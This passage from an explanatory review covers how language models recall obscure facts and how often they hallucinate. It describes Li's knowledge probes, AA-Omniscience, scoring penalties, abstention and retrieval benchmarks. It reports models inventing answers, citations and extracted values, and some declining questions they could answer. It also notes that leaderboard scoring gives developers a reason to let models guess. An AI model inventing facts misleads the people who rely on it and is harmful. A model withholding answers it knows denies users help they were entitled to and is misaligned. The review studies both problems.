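Smith and colleagues' formula leaves out how much text a model trained on. Developers have generally trained newer models on more text, so comparing models of the same size from different years could show whether the amount of text has an effect. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026, later revised) allows this comparison, since Li put the same 1,400 factual questions to 201 models from 27 developers.

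### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li wanted facts that a model cannot infer from other facts. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but most of these were easy, because a model can only write questions about facts it has memorised. For harder questions, Li took 557 facts from Wikidata, such as the founding years of museums and towns, and 345 from records of computer scientists and their publications. The remaining 97 were written by hand or came from earlier versions of the test.

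Each researcher question gives a name and asks for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Asking for this second detail makes it harder to earn full marks by guessing a popular field. The question also tells the model to say if it does not know the person.

Six models, which Li calls landmarks, determine how obscure a question is. A question goes into the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, or into tier 7 if none does. Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong.

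| Tier | Landmark | Example | Extra accuracy for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | capital of Norway | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | year of the Battle of Hastings | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion parameters) | founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | 22 points |
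| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unpublished) | founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 8 points |
| 7 | none | where the Russian river Bolshaya Khopa ends | 2 points |

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal scores 0. Naming only a researcher's field scores 0.5. A model's overall accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores, excluding 89 questions that Li later found ambiguous or wrong.

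### Accuracy and size

For 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li found that

accuracy ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

so each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The formula predicts 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 54% for 80 billion and 70% for 800 billion. It explains 91% of the variation between these models (R² = 0.91). However, Li had excluded some models that refused unusually often or that post-training seemed to have damaged. Among the 100 open models in the test of change over time, size alone explains 81%.

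Most of the gain from extra parameters comes in the middle tiers, because nearly every model can recall the facts in tier 1 and hardly any can recall those in tier 7. Li's idea of a frequency cutoff would predict this.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Li infers that these models store facts across all their parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), who checked the first version of the study in the LessWrong post *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, think the R² values exaggerate the difference between the two predictors. The number of parameters used per token varies little among these models, which lowers its R², and it predicts a model's size with only about 13% more error than the total does.

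Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of otherwise similar models. It helped most in tiers 3 and 4 and not at all in tier 7, which suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts but cannot supply ones it never stored.

### Newer models of the same size

To test whether models have improved at recalling facts, Li fitted a second formula to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

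accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

Here c is the monthly change in accuracy for models of a fixed size. Li estimated it at +0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33 points. The interval includes zero, so Li found no measurable improvement.

The interval still does not rule out a useful gain. Over the roughly 32 months covered, the central estimate adds up to about 4 points, close to what the same formula gives for doubling a model's parameters, and the interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 11. When Li left out the six models with fewer than a billion parameters, the estimate rose to 0.2 points a month and came close to statistical significance (p = 0.06).

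The data do rule out rapid progress. Under a proposed "densing law", models' ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that held for these questions, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 42 points. Reasoning has improved much faster than recall. Open models of a given size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA, though only ten models had published SimpleQA scores.

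Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn the result on change over time by comparing models only with others from the same developer or family, removing versions that reason before answering, dropping the landmark models and changing the scoring. The estimate always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. They conclude that recall of rare facts at a fixed size has not improved across generations of open models. But 0.4 points a month would amount to about 12 points over the period they examined, so their checks are better evidence against the densing law than against a modest gain.

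### How much text the models had seen

Li does not measure how much text each model trained on, but developers publish token counts for some of them, which allows a rough check. The last column below shows the size estimated from a model's accuracy using Li's formula, divided by the model's actual size. A value above 1 means the model is more accurate than is typical for its size.

| Model | Training tokens, according to its developer | Accuracy | Inferred size ÷ actual size |
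|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 trillion | 32.0% | 1.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 30.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 40.0% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 43.8% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 39.2% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 57.0% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 18 trillion | 49.7% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, with reasoning | 36 trillion | 43.6% | 1.2 |

The last column shows no clear trend from top to bottom, though it should rise if more text greatly improved recall. SmolLM2 1.7B trained on more than five times as many tokens as Gemma 2 2B, but its score is only about one point better after adjusting for size.

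Noise in the scores could easily hide a small benefit, though. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of parameters and trained on similar amounts of text, but their scores differ by nearly 5 points, about as much as doubling a model's size would add. Post-training is one likely reason. On tier 5, Llama 3 8B gave false answers to 40% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B to 3%, because the newer model declined to answer far more often.

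The check supports only the conclusion that, for models that have already seen trillions of tokens, training on several times more text does not obviously improve recall of obscure facts. This is compatible with the much larger benefit that Gottesman and colleagues observed, because the OLMo 2 model in their comparison had trained on about a thousand times as much text as their own model. The added text may also contain few mentions of the facts in question. More computer code, for example, will not help a model remember when a museum opened.

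Limited capacity is another possible explanation, since *Physics of Language Models* found that models can store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. But a model could also fail to learn a fact because it appeared too rarely, and Li's results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of the text itself. It counts facts in the published corpora of 21 public models and three custom ones, then predicts the models' accuracy from each fact's frequency, its specificity and the model's size. Together, these predicted accuracy better than measures based on repetition did. But the paper does not compare otherwise identical models trained on different amounts of text.

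### Famous names with forgotten dates

Li also looked at which facts models know. For questions about entities in Wikidata, prominence can be measured by the number of language editions of Wikipedia that cover the entity. Models were better at giving names than founding years, and the gap was widest for the most prominent entities:

| Wikipedia editions covering the entity | Questions | Correct when asked for a name | Correct when asked for a founding year |
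|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

Li's explanation is that a model needs enough mentions of each fact, and thousands of documents may name a famous bridge while only a few say when it opened. The founding years of journals were about 20 points easier than the journals' prominence would predict, whereas those of towns and other places were 31 points harder. Li suggests that a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia page, and that most other mentions of the town concern subjects such as weather, sport or transport.

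The 26-point gap for prominent entities is uncertain because it is based on 39 questions, and the name and year questions do not seem to be about the same entities. Nearly all the Wikidata questions are in tiers 3 to 7, so the sample leaves out most facts that small models know.

Still, it fits the explanation that familiar names make a model less likely to decline to answer. Li does not report how false answers vary with prominence, so the results cannot show whether models invent dates more often for well-known things.

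The results for researchers support the same conclusion. Models recognised researchers with fewer than 100 citations 7% of the time and those with more than 10,000 citations 59% of the time, but citations and a related measure together explained only about a third of the variation. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 citations in Li's data and created FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models. Only 18% of models recognised Dan Suciu, a database researcher with 24,000 citations. Li thinks tutorials, blog posts and software documentation account for much of the difference, though he did not count them in any training corpus.

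### Why years attract guesses

Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about years, compared with fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Much of this difference must come from knowledge, since capitals are among the most frequently repeated facts in any corpus. But the number of plausible answers probably matters too. As with birthdays, a guess among many possible years is usually wrong but still looks plausible.

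A model can also guess when "I don't know" is its most likely complete answer, because it writes one token at a time and many less likely answers can start with the same token. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 20% and spreads the remaining 80% evenly over the years 1900 to 1999, so that each year has a probability of 0.8%. If it writes years in two parts, the first part, "19", has a probability of 80%. A model that always picks the most likely token, as in Li's test, will write "19" and then has to complete a year. This is only an illustration, because models split numbers in different ways and post-training can raise the probability of declining to answer.

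### False answers in the hardest tiers

The hardest tiers make it possible to see what models do when their knowledge runs out. These figures are shares of all the questions in each tier, and most of the remainder are refusals:

| Model | Tier 5: correct / false | Tier 6: correct / false | Tier 7: correct / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% / 18% | 47% / 52% | 21% / 77% |
| GPT-5 | 80% / 5% | 44% / 26% | 17% / 31% |
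| GPT-5.5 | 95% / 4% | 67% / 31% | 20% / 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% / 5% | 60% / 15% | 20% / 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41% / 4% | 13% / 7% | 5% / 10% |

GPT-5.5 knew more of the facts in tiers 5 and 6 than GPT-4.1 and gave far fewer false answers there. In tier 7, where it knew no more than GPT-4.1, it invented answers almost as often. This is what one would expect if greater knowledge only moves fabrication to more obscure facts. GPT-5 knew about as much as GPT-4.1 but gave less than half as many false answers in tier 7, so the difference between those two must come mainly from how readily they decline to answer.

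Some of the correct answers in tier 7 are guesses. SmolLM2 360M, one of the smallest models, scored 18% there, slightly more than GPT-5. Some questions have few plausible answers, such as which country a hill is in, and a model can earn half a point by guessing a researcher's field. Li acknowledges that luck contributes to these scores.

Declining can also hide much of what a model knows. In tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 77% of questions correctly and 8% falsely, and declined the rest. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, answered 15% correctly and 1% falsely. If Sonnet 4 had stored the same facts, its caution prevented false answers to 7% of the questions but also correct answers to 62%. Li thinks it plausible that Sonnet 4 still held the facts, but the test cannot establish this.

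### Problems with the test

Sturb and LawrenceC found that 131 questions, about 9% of the total, were ambiguous or had the wrong answer. A quarter of the questions about researchers had this problem, usually because several researchers shared a name. Li, the study's only author, replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before publication.

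They also found an error in the scoring. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models, which guess more, and so flattened the line relating accuracy to size. With a flatter line, the same gain in accuracy implies a larger difference in estimated size. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

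Li's revision removes the penalty and estimates GPT-5.5's size at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In his reply, Li accepted that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The comparison over time does not depend on those estimates, because it uses only open models whose sizes are known.

Using six landmark models to define the tiers distorts some scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94% of tier 6 right but only 11% of tier 7, because its answers helped decide which questions went in each tier. The closely related Gemini 3 Flash, which was not a landmark, scored 80% and 24%. Four of the six landmarks are Qwen models, so the tiers partly reflect what Qwen's developers put in their training text. The range of facts is also narrow. In the three hardest tiers, 43% of the questions are about computer scientists.

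Refusals are the most serious problem for the comparison over time. A refusal scores the same as a false answer, so a cautious model seems to know less than it does. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 60% without reasoning and 77% with it, and the formula gave size estimates of 181 billion and 2.2 trillion parameters. If newer open models decline more often than older ones, their refusals could hide a real gain in stored facts. The first version's scoring penalised false answers but not refusals, and it also showed no gain over time. However, it too gave no credit for facts that a model knew but declined to state. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP*, a public database entry for the test, includes responses to individual questions, so researchers could check how much refusal rates have changed and repeat the analysis with models that decline about equally often.

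## AA-Omniscience: how much models know and how often they decline

Unlike Li's test, AA-Omniscience counts refusals and false answers separately. The AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis introduced it in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues designed it to measure both how much a model knows and what it does when it doesn't know.

### Questions for specialists

The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. For example, models must name the county that contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case, and the error JavaScript produces when a program uses the delete operator on super.prop. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then reworded or removed ambiguous ones. The researchers tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard, so models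 probably do much better on the questions most people ask. Fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts first published in 2025, so out-of-date training text can explain few of the errors.

Models answer without documents or search. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response. For example, when the question is about the energy content of coal coke, officially 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention.

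The test reports accuracy, the hallucination rate (false answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct) and a net score:

net score = 100 × (correct answers − false answers) / all questions

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It is zero when a model gives as many false answers as correct ones. A model that declined every question would also score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

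Subtracting the net score from accuracy, both as percentages, gives the percentage of all questions that the model answered falsely. Dividing that by the percentage of questions the model did not get right gives the hallucination rate. Readers can use these calculations to work out figures that Artificial Analysis does not highlight.

### Four models above zero

Only three models scored above zero at launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon became the fourth to do so, out of 40 models, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The table shows five models from that month. The false-answer column and the two negative net scores are calculated from the published rates.

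| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers ÷ all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 13 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but also less than half as many false ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the best net score and the highest hallucination rate in the table.

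Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had an 88% hallucination rate, meaning that when they didn't get a question right, they gave a false answer 88% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was at most 39%, so it must have given false answers to at least 53% of all the questions. Gemini 3 Pro cut that to 41% by knowing more.

By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the net score with 33, as Jackson and colleagues reported. It was no more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, which then scored 56% and ranked above it on accuracy. The published rankings imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave false answers to at most 24% of the questions, compared with at least 35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Since its accuracy was no higher, the drop must have come from more abstentions or partial answers.

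OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April, at 57%, but a net score of only 20. It therefore answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 86%. A version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, and the company warns against comparing scores between versions.

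Removing easy questions can lower a model's accuracy and net score without changing its hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. If the testers drop 30 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 43% and its net score from 40 to 14, but its hallucination rate stays at 50%. New questions could change that rate, as could the grading models the company has adopted since launch.

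### Two leaders on one test

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore gave false answers to about 12% of the questions, or about 57% of those it did not get right (its hallucination rate). Because the published scores are rounded, that rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. At the two next-highest settings, the model's accuracy was 78% and 77%, with implied hallucination rates of 57–59%.

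Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only about 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. A model's false answers as a share of all questions can't exceed its hallucination rate, so all three models gave fewer false answers than Claude Fable 5.2, regardless of their accuracy. LFM3-1.7B did so by abstaining or giving a partial answer about 92% of the time when it didn't get a question right.

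Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate came with lower accuracy. Its net score was not in the top three, where a version of Claude Fable 5.2 placed third with 64. Because Gemini gave so few false answers, its accuracy can't have been much above 65%.

A model with perfectly calibrated confidence could have a hallucination rate of 57%, so that rate alone does not prove frequent bluffing. Suppose a model's chance of being correct is 100% on 61 questions out of 100, 60% on another 30, and zero on the remaining nine. To get the best net score, it should answer the 30 as well as the 61, with an expected 18 right and 12 wrong. It would then have 79 correct answers, 12 false ones and nine abstentions, which matches Claude Fable 5.2's scores. If it declined the 30 as well, its hallucination rate would fall to zero, but it would withhold 18 correct answers and its net score would drop from 67 to 61.

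The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon may therefore partly reflect how sure each model has to be before it answers. The published scores can't show how many more questions Gemini 4 Carbon would get right if it guessed more often.

The two models' hallucination rates also cover different questions. Claude Fable 5.2's rate covers only the 21% of questions it did not get right, which are probably among the hardest and may include many of those with faulty official answers. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave the true answer each time, it would really have 82 correct answers and nine false ones per 100 questions, for a hallucination rate of 50%. The same mistakes would hardly change the rate of a model that gets most questions wrong. The 3% is hypothetical, but Sturb and LawrenceC found problems with 9% of the questions in Li's test.

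### Larger models know more but do not decline more reliably

Among open models, whose sizes are public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. At launch, they reported that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because Llama's hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also had a better net score than some models of similar or greater size.

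These models differ in size, training text and post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one factor. But it does fit Li's finding that accuracy rises with the number of parameters, and his view that developers choose separately how readily a model declines to answer.

A small model may even detect more easily that it lacks an answer. In OpenAI's example, a model with no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how confident it should be. Larger models also recognise more names, which may make them less likely to decline when they lack a particular detail. But they might estimate their own confidence more accurately. The results suggest that none of these effects is strong enough to produce a consistent trend.

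### Why models guess

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, one of which was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The birthday theorem shows that pretraining encourages such guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists after post-training because most tests reward it and developers select data, designs and training methods that improve test scores.

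OpenAI's 2025 preprint examined ten benchmarks used in influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing false statements.

A penalty for false answers changes when guessing is worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a false answer loses L points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can expect to score

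q − (1 − q) × L

if it answers. This is above zero only when

q > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a false answer (L) | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 (AA-Omniscience net score) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A blind guess at a birthday is not worth making once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 1/364 of a point. Much larger penalties are needed to discourage uncertain answers that are more likely to be right than a blind guess. The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

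The choice of penalty can change which model ranks higher on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave almost three times as many false answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a false answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L. The newer model therefore scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 points.

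The newer model had been declining some questions that it could get right, so its lower accuracy does not mean that it knew less. Kalai and colleagues, who call it GPT-5-mini, found that it became more accurate than o4-mini when the questions included the rules for scoring answers.

These results show that developers have a reason to let models guess, but not how much of the guessing this causes. Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 faced the same public leaderboards, and both were told that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong, yet their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience were 26% and 81%. Differences in post-training, and in how well each model can judge its own answers, must matter too.

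### Changing the main scores

Kalai and colleagues think separate hallucination tests will have little effect while the main scores reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

However, this combination can penalise correct answers. The table starts from Claude Fable 5.2's rounded scores and shows what would happen if its response to one question in 100 changed.

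| Change | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Points in the index, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 57% | 67 | 10.04 |
| Abstention becomes a correct answer | 80% | 60% | 68 | 10.00 |
| False answer becomes an abstention | 79% | 52% | 68 | 10.28 |
| False answer becomes a correct answer | 80% | 55% | 69 | 10.25 |

If the model correctly answered a question it had declined, its index score would fall slightly. Its 12 false answers would then be a larger share of the questions it did not get right, and the higher hallucination rate would outweigh the gain in accuracy. Its index score would also rise slightly more if it declined a question it had got wrong than if it answered that question correctly. The net score has neither problem, because it divides by all questions.

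The hallucination rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has improved, because it can rise when a model learns new facts, even if the model gives no more false answers.

### Correct answers withheld

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when a wrong answer is harmless and decline when it would be serious. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. They also tried a simple way to reduce false answers that requires no extra training. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

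The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The shares of false answers are calculated from the researchers' scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | False, without check | False, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
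| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check prevented roughly two to four false answers for every correct answer it withheld. Every model scored better with the check under a one-point penalty, but would score worse on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

Stating the rule in the question removed this conflict. When the question said that errors carried no penalty, the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Accuracy was then one or two points higher for all four models than with a single answer under the same rule.

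Stating the rule also showed that some models had been declining questions they could answer. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, even without the check, when the rule called for it to always give its best guess, though some of the extra correct answers were probably lucky. The other three models gained at most one point because they had been declining few questions.

When the question stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, again without the check. These models can therefore decline more often when told that errors lose points. But they did not decline often enough when the penalties were larger. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

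Training a model to decline can also reduce the number of correct answers it gives. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the "I don't know" labels prevented at least eight false answers for every correct answer lost, a better ratio than any of the four models achieved with the consistency check. However, that experiment used a different model and test, and its comparison was with a version that had already become less accurate from 50 passes of learning unfamiliar facts.

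Models may have to withhold more correct answers when developers want very few errors, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation. More knowledge could reduce this loss if it turned uncertain answers into confident ones. If a larger corpus mainly gave a model vague impressions of more subjects, the model would have more borderline answers to either give or withhold.

### Questions with no right answer

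Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model that declines always gives up some chance of being right. *HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues, also includes questions about invented things, such as non-existent animals, medicines and companies. A model loses no correct answers by declining those questions.

A program that declined everything would get a perfect result on such questions. HalluLens therefore also includes questions about real subjects from Wikipedia, to measure how often models decline questions that have answers. Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench results show why both kinds are needed, since part of the most cautious models' success came from a general tendency to decline questions.

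## Adding documents or web search to the question

The models in AA-Omniscience had to answer from memory, but the software around many chatbots can first search the web or a set of documents and copy passages from the results into the prompt. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If those passages include a birthday that the model never memorised, the model only has to copy it. The documents can also be newer than the training corpus, so search can supply next year's Hackergame titles once somebody publishes them.

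Adding documents or web search works very well for short questions with well-documented answers. When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA without search, it got 49% of the questions right and 44% wrong. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5-thinking got 95.1% right with web search, so at most about 5% of its answers can have been false. The two tests were set up differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 46 points. About 3% of SimpleQA's official answers are wrong, which leaves little room for improvement. On Li's questions, a model would have to be nearly 800 times as large to gain 46 points from parameters alone.

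The results are weaker when the search finds pages that are on topic but lack the answer, or when the user wants more than a single name or date.

### Deciding whether a passage is enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated the errors models make when the passages contain the answer from those they make when the passages don't. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for naming Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer may require combining several facts, but the passage has to contain the links between them. A passage that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born.

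A passage can meet this definition even if it is false. A web page that gives the wrong birthplace is still sufficient context for a question about the birthplace. This lets a system apply the test to a live question, when it has no official answer to compare with.

The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand, then looked for a program that could reproduce their labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Checking whether the passage contained the official answer matched 81%.

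Gemini then labelled three larger sets of questions. FreshQA has 452 questions about facts that can change, with hand-picked web pages that should support the answers. HotpotQA and Musique include many questions that require combining facts, and the researchers took 500 from each. Gemini judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of the Musique questions, although each comes with 20 passages. Some of these labels may be mistakes, because the 115 hand-labelled pairs did not come from Musique or HotpotQA.

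When the context limit was raised from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, the context contained enough information to answer somewhat more questions, but raising the limit again to 10,000 made almost no difference.

### Passages make models less likely to decline

Joren and colleagues compared how often three leading models of 2024 declined to answer with and without passages:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
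|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

The models also answered many questions that the passages had not settled, so the fall in how often they declined was not wholly an improvement. When the context was insufficient, they tended to give false answers more often than they declined, especially on questions that required several steps. Claude declined more often than Gemini and GPT-4o in these cases, and also got fewer questions right.

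Gemini's figures show the effect most clearly. Without passages, it declined 100% of the questions, so any answers it gave, false or correct, came only after the researchers had added text. Gemini must have known some of the answers from memory, so it probably declined every question partly because of how the prompt was worded.

Models still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly when the context was insufficient, and they answered the rest falsely or abstained. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Others combined information from the passage with facts the model had memorised. One question was about the role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passage listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, which the model had to recall from training.

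Models also gave false answers when the context was sufficient, so better retrieval alone would not have eliminated the errors. Some of these answers were based on a passage that contradicted the official answer. In other cases, the context contained all the facts needed, but the model combined them wrongly.

Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may raise a model's confidence, though they did not test this directly. A mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude might explain this. Recognising a name weakened Claude's default of declining to answer, and a passage about an obscure person might have a similar effect even if it omits the detail in question. A passage also gives the model specific names and dates to copy. If someone asks for a birthday and the passage gives a wedding date, the model may become more likely to answer with that date than with "I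 don't know".

In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues also found that models gave false answers more often about artworks by little-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations than about made-up ones. The models were more likely to decline questions about the made-up items. Fan and colleagues think this is because obscure items, unlike invented ones, leave some trace in the training corpus, enough to prompt a guess.

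### Instructions that add no fact

Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* (September 2026) shows that much newer models can also go wrong when the text they are given lacks the answer. The site, which runs a marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another, tested whether programs that extract data from web pages invent values for missing fields. Each test used two versions of a page, only one of which showed the answer. Both contained a decoy, such as an old price when the task asked for the current one. If the answer was missing, the program was supposed to return "null", meaning no value.

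The testers ran the models with and without an instruction to use null for anything not on the page and not to guess. These are some of the results for pages that lacked the answer:

| Model | Invented a value, without the instruction | Invented a value, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
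| Gemma 4 31B | 26 of 36 | 13 of 36 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 35 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| All 16 models | 70.7% | 20.2% |

The instruction contains no information about any product or author, so it can't have supplied a missing fact. It made the models more likely to leave a field blank, perhaps partly because it allowed blanks. A request for a list of fields can otherwise read as a demand to fill in every one. Smith and colleagues' request for exactly ten references created similar pressure.

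Each model had only one run of about 36 cases, so small differences between models mean little. The scores also cover only pages where the field was missing, so they don't show whether the instruction made models leave out values that were present. Commercial extraction services did no better than the models as a group. Even with the instruction, Firecrawl invented a value in 24 of 36 cases.

Telling a model to cite sources also gives it no new facts, and a model without search may invent the sources too. Fan and colleagues included this instruction with every question in their main test, and models without search often cited works that did not exist or got the details of real works wrong.

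### Long documents

Users can now paste whole books or reports into a prompt, which gives a model far more text to mistake for an answer. In *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, Dilmegani asked models about a metric that did not appear in a long document. The test has 204 questions and places material at the beginning, middle and end of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. A model's score is the share of cases in which it did not invent evidence for the metric.

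GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Kimi K2.6 94.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%, so it invented evidence about 19% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others.

These rankings differ from those for questions answered from memory. In the hardest tier of Li's test, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 72% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.8 to 10%. When they answered from a long document, GPT-5.5 invented less than Claude Opus 4.8. The questions are quite different, but the comparison suggests that a model that readily declines to answer from memory may invent more when it answers from a document, and vice versa.

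The scores do not show how well the models find a metric that is in the document.

### Withholding answers that are likely to be false

The obvious remedy is to have a second program check the passages and withhold the answer whenever they are insufficient. Joren and colleagues rejected this because it would also discard the 35–62% of answers that were correct. They combined the label with the model's confidence in its own answer:

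p(false) = σ(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient)

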